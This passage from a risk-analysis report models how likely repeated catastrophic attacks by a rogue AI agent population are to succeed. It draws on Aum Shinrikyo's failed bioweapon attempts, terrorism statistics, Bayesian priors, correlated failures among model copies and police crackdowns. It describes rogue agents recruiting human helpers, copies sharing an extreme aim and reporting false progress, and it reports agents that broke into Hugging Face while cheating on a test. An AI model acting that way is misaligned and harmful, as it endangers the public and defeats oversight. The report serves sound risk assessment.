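Physical work is the main reason digital labour does not translate directly into attempts. An agent can run a thousand copies of itself in parallel, but an hour of physical work still takes an hour and needs a person or machine to do it. Transformer describes a trial by the non-profit Active Site in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with the help of an AI model and some with only the internet. Between 5% and 7% of each group completed the three core tasks, and the model made no significant difference. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it provides little evidence of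 how much a late-2026 model would help. Transformer also reported in early 2026 that robotic laboratories could take over some of the work, but that complex jobs still involved too many steps to automate fully. If that changes, physical work will limit attempts less, and n could rise quickly.

Better AI assistance could also lead to more attempts by people. In Righetti's scenario where AI systems become good coaches for laboratory work and planning, the number of people able to make a dangerous virus grows elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker grows only sevenfold, from 0.15% to about 1%, because most of the people who gain this ability belong to groups that are less likely to try. Attempts by people who control their AI tools don't count as attempts by rogue agents, but a rogue agent looking for willing human partners would have more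 to choose from.

A strong actor can also pose more risk than a much larger number of weak ones. *Who Should We Fear More*, by Sandberg and Nelson, models an attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed, with powerful actors more likely to complete each one. Suppose that a weak actor has a 50% chance at every step and a strong one 90%. With ten steps, the strong actor is about 360 times as likely to finish, so it poses more risk than a hundred weak ones combined. With three steps, it is only about six times as likely to finish, so the hundred weak actors pose more risk. A growing population of weak agents therefore matters most for attacks with few steps, or if AI removes steps that used to stop them.

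The running example's ten attempts a year is a high rate compared with the human record, between three and thirty times the estimated worldwide frequency of biological crimes and terrorism. Most of those incidents were also far too small to count as attempts at a catastrophe. A rogue population might try other kinds of attack, and it would not share all the human reasons for holding back. But to make ten serious attempts a year, it would need money, helpers and secrecy on a scale that no known group of human attackers has sustained for a decade.

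## Estimating the chance that one attempt succeeds

The obvious way to estimate p is to divide successes by attempts. This is rarely possible because people have made so few serious attempts, but the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, the closest human example of a persistent agent, made about a dozen in five years.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Shoko Asahara founded Aum Shinrikyo in Tokyo in 1984 as a yoga circle with fifteen followers. According to Olson's *Aum Shinrikyo* (1999), it probably had between 20,000 and 40,000 members worldwide by 1995, and one of its leaders put its wealth at about $1.5 billion. The group turned to mass violence in early 1990. All its candidates lost badly in that February's parliamentary election, to the amusement of the press, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. Asahara then taught that only followers could be saved and that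 mass destruction would purify the world. By April, members had made a first, unsuccessful biological attack in Tokyo to punish the voters.

More biological attempts followed, with no reported injuries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo* counts at least nine, all failures, while *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* counts ten. Olson describes one in March 1995 that failed because a member deliberately left the weapon harmless. It still meets this report's definition of an attempt because the group had moved beyond planning.

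Two chemical attacks did kill people. In June 1994 members attacked a neighbourhood in Matsumoto that was home to three judges expected to rule against the group in a property dispute. Seven people died at the time, and an eighth died in 2008. The attack on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995 killed 13 people and injured more than 5,800. In *Other Violent Incidents*, Japan's Ministry of Justice also lists several chemical attacks on individuals, but these were not attempts to cause mass casualties.

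Most of the biological failures seem to have had a common cause. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports the findings of a study led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, which included interviews with former members. The people in charge of the biological programme lacked practical experience of the work, and its chief expert had trained in a different speciality. Senior leaders did much of the daily work themselves and exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, so he had poor information about whether the programme was worth continuing. Olson adds that the group was good at recruiting educated people, but most were young and inexperienced and few were biologists. A new attempt by the same people under the same leaders was likely to fail for the same reasons, so ten failures provide much less information than ten independent ones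 would.

The group persisted anyway, which Danzig called "striking." It eventually switched to chemical weapons, and both of its mass attacks with them killed people. If an attempt counts as a success when it kills more than five people, none of the ten biological attempts succeeded and both chemical ones did. The overall success rate of 17% is therefore a poor estimate for either type of weapon. If the threshold is a thousand deaths, all twelve attempts failed.

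Police did not raid the group's premises until almost five years after its first attempt and almost nine months after the Matsumoto attack. They at first suspected a man who lived next to the Matsumoto site. Police forces in different prefectures shared information poorly, and the authorities were reluctant to investigate a religious organisation. By March 1995 police were preparing raids, and Asahara found out. Japan's Ministry of Justice, in *Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, states that he ordered the subway attack to prevent them. The raids began within two days of the attack, and police arrested more than 200 key members in the following weeks.

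Danzig's study called the earlier police work "remarkably lax", but found that even occasional police action led Aum to shelve its weapons programmes several times. Aum's results therefore reflect weak opposition as well as poor skills. Since p depends partly on the chance that somebody intervenes, the same group might have had a lower p in a country with more attentive police.

### What a record without successes can prove

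Suppose an analyst has a record of 20 attempts and no catastrophe, somewhat longer than Aum's. Asking which values of p would make 20 straight failures surprising is better than dividing successes by attempts, which gives a p of zero and is clearly too confident.

If the attempts are independent and p is the same for each, the chance that all 20 fail is (1 − p)^20. This is 90% if p is 0.5%, 36% if p is 5%, and only 1% if p is 20%. The usual 95% upper bound is the value at which the chance falls to 5%:

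(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of failures, which gives 15%.

The bound means that if p were above 14%, a run of 20 failures would occur less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that p is probably close to 14%, and it is little use for estimating the cumulative probability. Twenty failures are compatible with a p of zero, which would make a catastrophe impossible, and with a p of 14%, which would make one practically certain within the next 100 attempts.

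If success means killing at least a thousand people, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 22% for Aum's twelve attempts. But if the ten biological failures all had one cause and count as a single observation, there are only three observations, and the bound rises to 63%.

To get a single figure for the next 100 attempts, the analyst needs a prior, which describes how plausible each value of p was before the record began. Beta distributions, written Beta(a, b), are convenient priors for an unknown probability. The average of Beta(a, b) is a / (a + b). Each success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 1 to b.

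A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every value of p from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Twenty failures turn it into Beta(1, 21), so the chance that the next attempt fails is 21/22. If it does fail, the distribution becomes Beta(1, 22), and the chance that the following attempt fails is 22/23. The chance that the next 100 all fail is the product of 100 such fractions:

21/22 × 22/23 × ... × 120/121 = 21/121 ≈ 17%

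Everything between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels. The chance of at least one success is therefore 83%.

Suppose the analyst starts with a Beta(1, 199) prior, whose mean is 0.5%, as in the running example. After 20 failures, it becomes Beta(1, 219). The chance that the next 100 attempts all fail is then 219/319, or 69%, so the chance of at least one success is 31%.

The two analysts used the same record and method, so their estimates differ only because their priors do. Before any attempts, the first analyst's uniform prior implies a 99% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, and the second's Beta(1, 199) prior implies 33%. This is below the 39% in the running example because that analyst is uncertain about p, which is the same for every attempt. The 20 failures lower the first analyst's estimate from 99% to 83% and the second's from 33% to 31%.

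The uniform prior is an extreme choice here, even though it looks neutral, because it assigns a 50% probability to more than half of all attempts causing a catastrophe. Beta(1, 199) is equivalent to starting with the uniform prior and then observing 198 failures. Anyone who uses it must explain where that much information came from, if not from observed attempts. The source could be expert judgement or an analysis of the steps an attacker has to complete, but either could be badly wrong.

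More data would eventually settle the disagreement. After 600 failures, the two analysts would put the chance of a success in the next 100 attempts at 14% and 11%, and the 95% upper bound on p would be about 0.5%. But no government would knowingly allow 600 serious attempts to get a better estimate, so for the foreseeable future the estimate will depend on the choice of prior.

### How p depends on the number of deaths

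Terrorism in general has left a much larger record. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) used a database of 13,274 fatal attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007. They estimated the chance that at least one attack in those 40 years would be as deadly as the 11 September 2001 attack on New York, which they counted as killing 2,749 people.

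Death tolls from terrorism have a heavy-tailed distribution. Most attacks kill few people, but very large tolls are far more common than they would be if tolls clustered around an average, as people's heights do. In the database, 994 attacks killed ten or more people. Above that level, Clauset and Woodard found that the tolls fit a power law:

P(at least x deaths, given at least 10) = (x / 10)^(−1.4)

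A toll ten times as high is therefore about 25 times as rare, because 10^1.4 is about 25.

The simplest version of the calculation uses the same formula as for independent attempts. About 7.5% of the deadly attacks killed ten or more people, and under the power law each of those had about a 1 in 2,600 chance of killing at least 2,749. The chance for any deadly attack was therefore about 1 in 35,000. Over 13,274 attacks, the chance of at least one that large is 1 − exp(−13,274 / 35,000), or 32%.

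Clauset and Woodard's main method allows for uncertainty about the shape of the tail. They removed the 2001 attack from the data, drew thousands of random samples from the remaining attacks, fitted a curve to each sample and averaged the results. They repeated this with other types of curve because they could not tell from the data which type was right. The estimated chance of an attack that large ranged from 11% to 35%, and the highest estimate had an uncertainty range of 18% to 67%. They concluded that the 2001 attack was not a statistical outlier, even though it killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest attack in the database.

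They also forecast the chance of another attack that large between 2012 and 2021. With 2,000 deadly attacks a year, it was 19% to 46%, depending on the curve. With 400 a year, it was 4% to 12%.

In *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, published with the paper in the *Annals of Applied Statistics*, Mohler (2013) argued that the paper's method fits medium-sized attacks well at the expense of the largest ones, which matter most here. Considering only attacks with explosives, Clauset and Woodard had estimated a 37% chance of one as deadly as the 2001 attack. Mohler fitted a separate curve to the 43 deadliest of these attacks and got about 4%, but conceded that the sample might be too small.

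The stated margins of error may also be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the method six times on artificial data with a known true probability. In two of the tests, ranges that should have contained the true probability 90% of the time did so only 64% and 71% of the time. In the other four, the ranges contained it about as often as they should.

Gill (2013) objected to treating 40 years of attacks as draws from one unchanging distribution, because terrorism had faded in some regions during that time and appeared in others. White (2013) used assassinations of American presidents to illustrate the problem. No president had been assassinated by 1864, so a forecast for the next 40 years based only on the record would have been zero. Assassins then killed three of the ten presidents who held office between 1865 and 1901. Extrapolating from that period would have given five assassinations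 in the twentieth century, but there was one. Similarly, a long run of failed attacks does not ensure that p will stay low.

These objections concern the 11–35% estimate. The 1 in 35,000 figure should not be used as a per-attempt chance either, because the database contains only attacks that killed someone, as only two of Aum's dozen attempts did. Gill points out that the database also misses attacks that the attackers called off, and that governments sometimes keep quiet about those they foil. These omissions make the chance of a large death toll look too high. But most of the attackers in the database were not trying to kill thousands of people, which makes the chance look too low for those who are.

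The steepness of the distribution is more useful for estimating p. The table applies the simple power law to different thresholds.

| Threshold (deaths) | Chance per deadly attack | Chance of at least one in 13,274 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 8,400 | 79% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 212,000 | 6% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 5.3 million | 0.25% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 130 million | 0.01% |

If the same slope applied to the attempts in the running example, and 0.5% were the chance that one attempt causes a thousand deaths, p for ten thousand deaths would be 0.02%. The cumulative probability over 100 attempts would fall from 39% to 2%. For a million deaths, p would be about 0.00003% and the cumulative probability about 0.003%. An analyst who estimates p for one threshold and applies it to another can therefore be wrong by a factor of thousands.

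The slope is uncertain, especially in the lower rows of the table, because no attack in the database killed as many as 3,000 people. A power law also has no maximum, although there is a limit to how many people any real weapon can kill. Mohler doubted that attacks with knives or guns could kill ten thousand. If they can't, the table overestimates the chance of very large tolls from such weapons. For an attack whose effects spread by themselves, the chance might fall more slowly as the threshold rises. Clauset and Woodard note that chemical and biological attacks can be very large but have been rare at every size, so there is little data for measuring their slope.

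### Why destroying humanity would be so hard

For the most severe attacks, no measured distribution helps estimate the chance of success. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) consider it possible in theory that terrorists could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, but extremely unlikely in the near to medium term.

Their main reason is that a small group could cause such great harm only with very advanced technology or by manipulating governments into doing the damage. Both require rare expertise. Technology is especially hard for terrorists to use when it depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain through years of practice.

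The attackers would also have to want to kill nearly everyone. Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that a few of the world's eight billion people do. But such an attack would be much harder for one person than for a group, and all of the group's members would have to accept the aim. Few ideologies could persuade them that nearly everyone should die.

Kallenborn and Ackerman also consider indirect attacks, in which terrorists sabotage a safeguard against some other disaster or provoke governments into a reaction that does the real damage. Such attacks might need only modest skills, but they would threaten humanity only if circumstances happened to be right. A group without the skill for a direct attack would therefore depend heavily on luck.

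Kallenborn and Ackerman quote the Irish Republican Army telling its enemies, "We only have to be lucky once." Repeated attempts raise the chance of at least one success, but persistence helps much only if p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is not too small. If p is one in a million, even 10,000 attempts give only about a 1% chance of success.

Past failures are poor evidence about this p. Kallenborn and Ackerman warn that a successful attempt might have little in common with those that failed. If success means extinction, the record will also show no successes whatever p is, because nobody would survive to record one. Survivors could record an attack that killed thousands or even millions, so for those thresholds a record without successes is at least some evidence.

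The obstacles Kallenborn and Ackerman describe weaken as the threshold for catastrophe falls, so they don't make a smaller catastrophe equally unlikely. Kallenborn and Ackerman have little doubt that terrorists could cause mass deaths.

### From human attackers to AI agents

Aum had legal status, property, money and thousands of obedient members. A rogue AI population would have none of these at first, but it would have far more specialist knowledge than Aum's scientists. Its chance of success per attempt could be higher or lower than a human group's, depending largely on whether such groups fail for lack of knowledge or for lack of practical skill.

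Suppose that a human attempt succeeds only if the attackers know what to do (50%), can carry out the practical work (5%), and then escape interference and cause enough deaths (20%). If each percentage assumes that the earlier conditions hold, the chance of success, p, is their product, 0.5%. An AI agent with perfect knowledge would raise the first figure to 100% but only double p, to 1%. If the agent also had to rely on inexperienced helpers who were half as good at the practical work, p would fall back to 0.5%. If the chance of knowing what to do were instead 5% and the chance of carrying out the practical work 50%, perfect knowledge would multiply p by twenty, from 0.5% to 10%.

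Aum's history suggests that practical skill is the greater obstacle, at least for biological attacks. Danzig said the work requires a "hands-on feel", and Aum's members did not acquire it in five years despite having laboratories and chances to try again. An AI agent could explain a task to a human helper, but the helper would still have to do it and notice when something went wrong. AI assistance made no significant difference in the Active Site trial of laboratory novices, but newer models may do better, particularly if they can watch the work and correct mistakes as they happen.

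Kallenborn and Ackerman's point about tacit knowledge therefore also applies to AI agents, though possibly not for long. They expected AI and other new technology to lower the barriers to very destructive attacks. A rogue agent that could direct automated equipment would need less help from people and could gain practical experience itself. For an attack carried out entirely by computer, an agent's lack of a body would matter much less, and failed biological attacks like Aum's would be little help in estimating p.

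Assembling a group with the same extreme aim could also stop being difficult, because copies of one model could share an aim from the start, without an ideology or recruitment. The copies would have no obvious counterpart to the Aum member who made the group's weapon harmless in March 1995. Human helpers could still refuse, but only if they understood what they were helping with.

AI agents might share another of Aum's weaknesses: its leaders exaggerated their progress because Asahara rewarded good news. Training can likewise reward an agent for appearing to succeed, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to cheat on a test. If rogue agents reported false progress to one another, they might keep launching attempts that had no chance of working. Code is easy to test, so false reports about it should not last long. Physical work is harder to check from a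 distance, and an agent might have to rely on what a frightened or dishonest helper told it.

Human records therefore don't give a value of p that analysts can apply directly to AI agents. If success means killing at least a thousand people, the records give no good reason to rule out a p of either 0.05% or 5%. Over 100 independent attempts, the cumulative probability of at least one success is about 5% at the lower value and more than 99% at the higher one.

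## Adjusting for failures that share a cause

The 39% in the running example depends on the attempts being independent. That is plausible if they fail through bad luck, such as a guard happening to look in at the wrong moment, but much less plausible if they fail because the attackers lack something they need. If one copy of an AI model lacks knowledge of an essential step, the other copies probably lack it too, and a hundred attempts that all leave out that step are little more likely to succeed than one. People can have the same problem, as Aum Shinrikyo's repeated biological failures suggest.

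### One unknown behind every attempt

Suppose nobody knows whether the population's method can work at all. There is a 10% chance that it can, in which case every attempt has a 5% chance of success, and a 90% chance that it can't. The average chance per attempt is still 0.5%. But a method that can't work will never produce a success, so

P(at least one success) = 0.1 × (1 − 0.95^100) + 0.9 × 0 ≈ 9.9%

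The cumulative probability falls from 39% to about 10%, although the number of attempts and the average p are unchanged. More attempts would hardly raise it, because it can never exceed the 10% chance that the method works.

Failures are also much more informative than in the independent case. A workable method fails 50 times in a row with a probability of 0.95^50, or 7.7%, while an unworkable one always does. After 50 failures, the chance that the method can work is therefore

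(0.1 × 0.077) / (0.1 × 0.077 + 0.9) ≈ 0.85%

The remaining 50 attempts then have a combined chance of about 0.8%, compared with 22% if the attempts were independent. Most of the risk comes early, with the first ten attempts accounting for four of the ten percentage points.

A success would be just as informative, because it would prove that the method works and raise the next attempt's chance of success from 0.5% or less to 5%.

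### The general formula

In practice p could have many possible values, not just zero and 5%. A beta distribution can describe this uncertainty, as it did for learning from a record of failures. If all attempts share one unknown p with the distribution Beta(a, b), then

P(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × ... × (b + n − 1)/(a + b + n − 1)

As before, each fraction is the chance that the next attempt fails if all the earlier ones did.

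The correlation between the outcomes of any two attempts is 1/(a + b + 1). An analyst can therefore keep the average, a/(a + b), at 0.5% and make a + b smaller to represent a stronger shared cause.

The result can be expressed as an *effective number of attempts*, the number of independent attempts with the same average p that would give the same cumulative probability, C. This number is ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − average p). The table applies this formula to 100 attempts with an average p of 0.5%.

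| What the analyst believes about the shared p | Correlation between two attempts | Cumulative probability | Effective number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5% | 0 | 39% | 100 |
| Beta(1, 199) | 0.5% | 33% | 81 |
| Beta(0.1, 19.9) | 4.8% | 17% | 36 |
| 10% chance of 5%, otherwise zero | 4.5% | 9.9% | 21 |
| Beta(0.01, 1.99) | 33% | 4.1% | 8 |
| All attempts succeed or all fail | 100% | 0.5% | 1 |

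Correlations that look negligible have a large effect here. With a correlation below 5%, 100 attempts can be worth as few as 21.

The correlation alone doesn't determine the cumulative probability, however. A beta distribution with exactly the same average and correlation as the "10% chance of 5%" case gives a cumulative probability of 17%, not 10%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves more generally that two groups of AI models can have identical individual error rates and identical correlations between every pair, yet differ in how often all their members fail together. An analyst who knows only the correlation between attempts still has to estimate how likely it is that no attempt can work.

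### Whether variation helps or hurts

These results seem to contradict Sotos's claim in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* about P, each capable entity's annual chance of ending civilisation. Sotos states that letting P vary around a fixed average always shortens survival, so the basic model, which gives every entity the same P, is a civilisation's best case. The claim holds for one kind of variation but not for another.

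If two entities each have a P of 20%, the chance of surviving the year is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. If one is known to have a P of 10% and the other 30%, the average is still 20%, but the chance of surviving is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. Sotos is right about this case and about any other list of known values. The geometric mean of positive numbers is never larger than their arithmetic mean, so a product of numbers with a fixed average is greatest when they are all equal.

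Now suppose that both entities have the same unknown P, which is equally likely to be 10% or 30%. The chance of survival is 81% in the first case and 49% in the second, which averages 65%. This is higher than the 64% chance if P were known to be 20%, so the variation makes survival more likely. By Jensen's inequality, if a curve bends upwards, the average of its values is at least as high as its value at the average. The survival probability (1 − P)^(E × y) bends upwards as a function of P whenever E × y is greater than 1. Sotos bases the remark on "the positive exponent" in this formula, but for a shared, uncertain P, an exponent above 1 has the opposite effect.

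If each entity's P is instead drawn separately, with an equal chance of being 10% or 30%, the chance of surviving the first year is exactly 64%, the same as without variation. When each entity acts only once, separate uncertainty about each one's P doesn't change the overall chance of survival.

The gaps widen as exposure grows. With ten entities, survival is 10.7% if all have a P of 20%, 9.9% if five have 10% and five have 30%, and 18.8% if all ten share a P that is either 10% or 30%. Using Sotos's own figures, if 180,000 capable people all share a P that is equally likely to be one in ten million or one in a hundred million, the median survival time is about 100 years. Using the average P instead would give 70 years.

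Sotos supports the remark with an extreme case, in which one entity acquires the technology in order to end civilisation and so has a P of 1. Survival is then impossible, whatever the others do. But this example again assumes that each entity's P is known. If there were instead a 1 in 180,000 chance that all 180,000 people had a P of 1, and otherwise they all had a P of 0, the average P would be the same and civilisation would almost certainly survive.

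When copies of one AI model try one method against the same defences, their outcomes depend more on a single shared unknown than those of attacks by humans with different motives and skills, which are closer to independent.

Shared uncertainty about p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, lowers the cumulative probability only if the average p stays fixed. Analysts often start from the most likely p rather than the average. Suppose an analyst thinks p is probably 0.05% and calculates a 4.9% chance of a catastrophe in 100 attempts. If the analyst then allows a 10% chance that p is really 5%, the cumulative probability rises to 14%, because the average p is now about eleven times as high. An estimate that ignored the possibility of being badly wrong about p will usually rise when that possibility is included.

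### Repeated attempts by one model

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from earlier work in which small, openly available language models tried each of 128 maths problems many times. On any one problem, the results matched the formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k for k attempts, so the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially. The average success rate across all the problems approached 100% much more slowly, following a power law.

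The slow average comes from differences between the problems. A small fraction had such a low p that they remained unsolved after very many attempts, and as the easier problems dropped out, these made up more and more of the failures. To get the average success rate, Schaeffer and colleagues add up the results over the distribution f(p) of single-attempt chances:

average success after k attempts = 1 − ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp

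The same formula applies when p is uncertain but shared by every attempt. An analyst who doesn't know how hard an attack would be for a given model is like someone who has picked one of the 128 problems at random and has to guess whether the model will ever solve it. The analyst's forecasts for successive tries at that problem aren't independent, because they all depend on its unknown difficulty, even though the tries themselves may be independent once that difficulty is fixed.

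If p follows a beta distribution, the chance that all n attempts fail eventually falls in proportion to n^(−a). When a is 0.1, making ten times as many attempts divides that chance by only about 1.26. The next table shows how this changes how much persistence helps the attacker when the average p is 0.5%.

| Attempts | Independent | 10% chance of 5%, otherwise zero | Beta(0.1, 19.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
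| 10 | 4.9% | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| 100 | 39% | 9.9% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 10% | 33% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 10% | 46% |

The choice of model hardly matters for ten attempts, but for a thousand the cumulative probability can be near certainty, one in three or one in ten, depending on the model. Under the beta distribution in the last column, p is more likely than not to be below one in 10,000, but it is never zero, so the cumulative probability keeps rising slowly with more attempts.

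If a model fails a maths problem 1,000 times, we still can't tell whether its chance of success per attempt, p, is zero or one in 10,000. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a curve to the success rates across the whole set of problems and use it to estimate how many have a p too low to measure. We can't do the same for catastrophic attacks because nobody has a comparable set of them.

The pattern was much starker in a late-2026 cybersecurity test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The network's design had passed a security review and contained no intentionally planted way in, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed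 run. Constantin (2026) gives their totals as 11 out of 11 and 12 out of 12, respectively, in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

The outcome therefore depended entirely on which model made the attempt, and repeating the attempt with the same model did not change the result. Someone who had watched only the older model would have correctly expected it to keep failing, but would have been badly wrong to expect the same of its successors. The shared unknown in the running example has the same limit. Fifty failures cut the chance of success in the next 50 attempts to 0.8%, but only for the same model and method. If the population switched to a new model with its own 10% chance of having a workable method, the next 50 attempts would have a 9% chance of at least one success.

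The number of runs is small. Twelve successes in a row are compatible with any p from about 78% to 100%, and ten failures in a row would be compatible with a p as high as 26%. AISI also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and a network test has little in common with an attack that needs physical work. The result is good evidence that outcomes of repeated attempts can cluster by model, but it does not measure the correlation between attempts at a catastrophe.

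Copies of one model don't always get the same result. On an earlier and easier AISI network, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in three of ten, according to the technology site The Decoder. A p of 20% gives an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so repeated attempts help on that network. Repetition seems to matter most when a task is near the limit of a model's ability, because all the copies fail at tasks far beyond that limit and one attempt is enough for tasks well within it.

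### Different models, similar failures

A rogue population could try to get around these shared limits by running several different models. How much this would help depends on whether the models fail at different things.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, most of them on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. On one set, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the other set, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture had more errors in common, as did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the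 same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

These percentages measure how often two models that fail make the same mistake. The cumulative probability depends on how often they fail together, whether or not they make the same mistake, so the percentages can't be used as the correlation between attempts. They do suggest that models share sources of error, and that replacing one model with another may leave those errors in place.

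Chen measured joint failure directly and found that all 67 models, from 21 providers, failed on the same 5.2% of 330 maths problems. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted only about 2%. The 5.2% figure comes from 17 problems, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but every version of the calculation found more joint failure than the pairwise model predicted. All the models seem to fail on a small core of problems, much like the unworkable method in the running example. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without offering a choice of answers, which attackers don't have either, every model failed on the same 12.7%.

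Changing providers also reduced correlation only slightly. In a smaller group of 15 models, the average correlation between errors was 0.53 for models from the same family and 0.46 for models from different families.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, translates correlations of this kind into an effective number. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli compared their judgements with the majority view of 100 people. For k voters whose errors have an average correlation of φ,

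effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

With φ at 0.39, the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more could never raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

This formula was designed for averages and votes, so it is only a rough guide to the chance of at least one success. For 100 attempts with a correlation of 0.39, it gives an effective number of 2.5. A beta distribution with the same correlation and an average p of 0.5% gives an effective number of about 7 and a cumulative probability of 3.5%. Both effective numbers are far below 100, but the second is nearly three times the first.

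Voting results also understate what attackers gain from variety. A panel of judges has to settle on one answer without knowing which judge is right, and Kohli found that nine judges together did at best barely better than the best one alone. Attackers can make several different attempts and see which one works. On the same questions, the best single model was wrong 28% of the time, but all nine were wrong together only 5.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, all nine would almost never have failed together, so the errors were far from independent. Even so, trying all nine models removed more than four fifths of the best model's failures.

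### Varied attackers and shared weaknesses

Using different methods can restore much of the risk that a shared cause of failure removes. Suppose five groups make 20 attempts each, and each group uses its own model and method. Each method has a separate 10% chance of being workable, and each attempt with a workable method has a 5% chance of success. A given group then has a 6.4% chance of succeeding at least once, and there is a 28% chance that at least one of the five groups succeeds. With a hundred different methods, each tried once, the chance of at least one success returns to 39%.

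Separate methods may be hard to find. If a few openly available models are much better than the rest, most groups will probably run one of them. Asking a single model for a hundred plans may not produce much variety either. Wu and colleagues, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that code written by a language model varied less than the code it had learned from, and that changing the instructions or randomness settings did not solve the problem. Plans that look different could still depend on the same false assumption.

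In this example, the cumulative probability for a mixed population therefore falls between 10% and 39%, and the number of copies does not show where in that range it lies. An analyst can better judge this by asking how many of the likely reasons for failure would disappear if the attackers changed their model, helpers or plan. Switching to a better model might supply missing knowledge, but a physical obstacle that no present model can overcome would remain.

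Attempts can also share a cause of success. If many targets depend on the same flawed safeguard, different attackers may all find the flaw. An improvement in one group's model may also reach the other groups at about the same time. Zero Energy is a small example, because a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, and that kind of advantage can help every run.

The 10% figure doesn't reflect this danger because it is only the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. The expected number of successes in 100 attempts is 0.5 with or without the shared cause, but the shared cause concentrates them in fewer decades. When the attempts are independent, a decade with at least one catastrophe has a 23% chance of having more than one. In the version with a 10% chance that every attempt has a p of 5%, that figure is 97% if nobody fixes the weakness and the attacks continue.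 The chance of five or more catastrophes in a decade rises from about 1 in 6,000 to about 1 in 18.

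## Adjusting for detection and crackdowns

The calculations so far assume that the attackers make all 100 attempts whatever happens. In practice, a failed attack may alert people, who then hunt down the attackers or strengthen their defences. Either kind of crackdown lowers the cumulative probability, by an amount that depends mainly on whether it affects all the attackers or only the group that made the attempt.

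### The race between success and removal

Suppose that each failed attempt has a chance c of ending the campaign, because defenders remove the attackers before they can try again. Let S be the probability that the attackers eventually succeed. The first attempt succeeds with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − c) it fails and the attackers survive, which puts them back where they started, with the same probability S. Therefore

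S = p + (1 − p)(1 − c) × S, which gives S = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))

If p is 0.5% and c is 5%, S is about 9%, even with unlimited time. The average campaign lasts 18 attempts, or less than two years at ten attempts a year, so nearly all of that risk falls within the running example's decade.

When p and c are both small, S is close to p / (p + c), so it depends almost entirely on their ratio. Here each attempt is ten times as likely to lead to removal as to success, so attackers are removed before they succeed about ten times out of eleven. If both chances were a tenth as large, S would be about the same, but the campaign would last about ten times as long.

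If the population consists of 20 independent groups and a crackdown removes only the group responsible for the failed attempt, each group has a 9.1% chance of succeeding before it is removed. The chance that at least one group succeeds is then 1 − (1 − 0.091)^20, or about 85%.

The 85% assumes that every group continues until it succeeds or defenders remove it. That takes about 365 attempts in total, or several decades at the pace of the running example. If each group can make at most five attempts, or 100 in total, local crackdowns lower the cumulative probability for the decade only from 39% to 36%. A population-wide crackdown with the same c lowers it to 9%.

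| Chance that a failure leads to removal (c) | Crackdown ends the whole population (at most 100 attempts) | Crackdown ends one of 20 groups (at most 5 attempts each) | Crackdown ends one of 20 groups (unlimited attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39% | 39% | 100% |
| 1% | 26% | 39% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 9% | 36% | 85% |
| 20% | 2.5% | 29% | 39% |
| 100% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |

The last row shows the effect of a crackdown that reaches only the group responsible for a failure. Even if every failure led to that group's removal, the 20 groups would still get one attempt each, and the chance that at least one succeeds would be 9.5%. That is slightly higher than the risk when each failure has only a 5% chance of leading to the removal of the whole population. If new groups replace those that defenders remove, local crackdowns might not reduce the risk at all.

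A crackdown on one group can spread to others that share something with it, such as a funding source or a hosting company. When groups have less in common, an investigation of one is less likely to lead to the rest.

Attackers who see a crackdown coming may also strike immediately, as Aum Shinrikyo did before the 1995 police raids. If each of the 20 groups made one last attempt before a population-wide crackdown, the probability would rise from 9% to about 18%.

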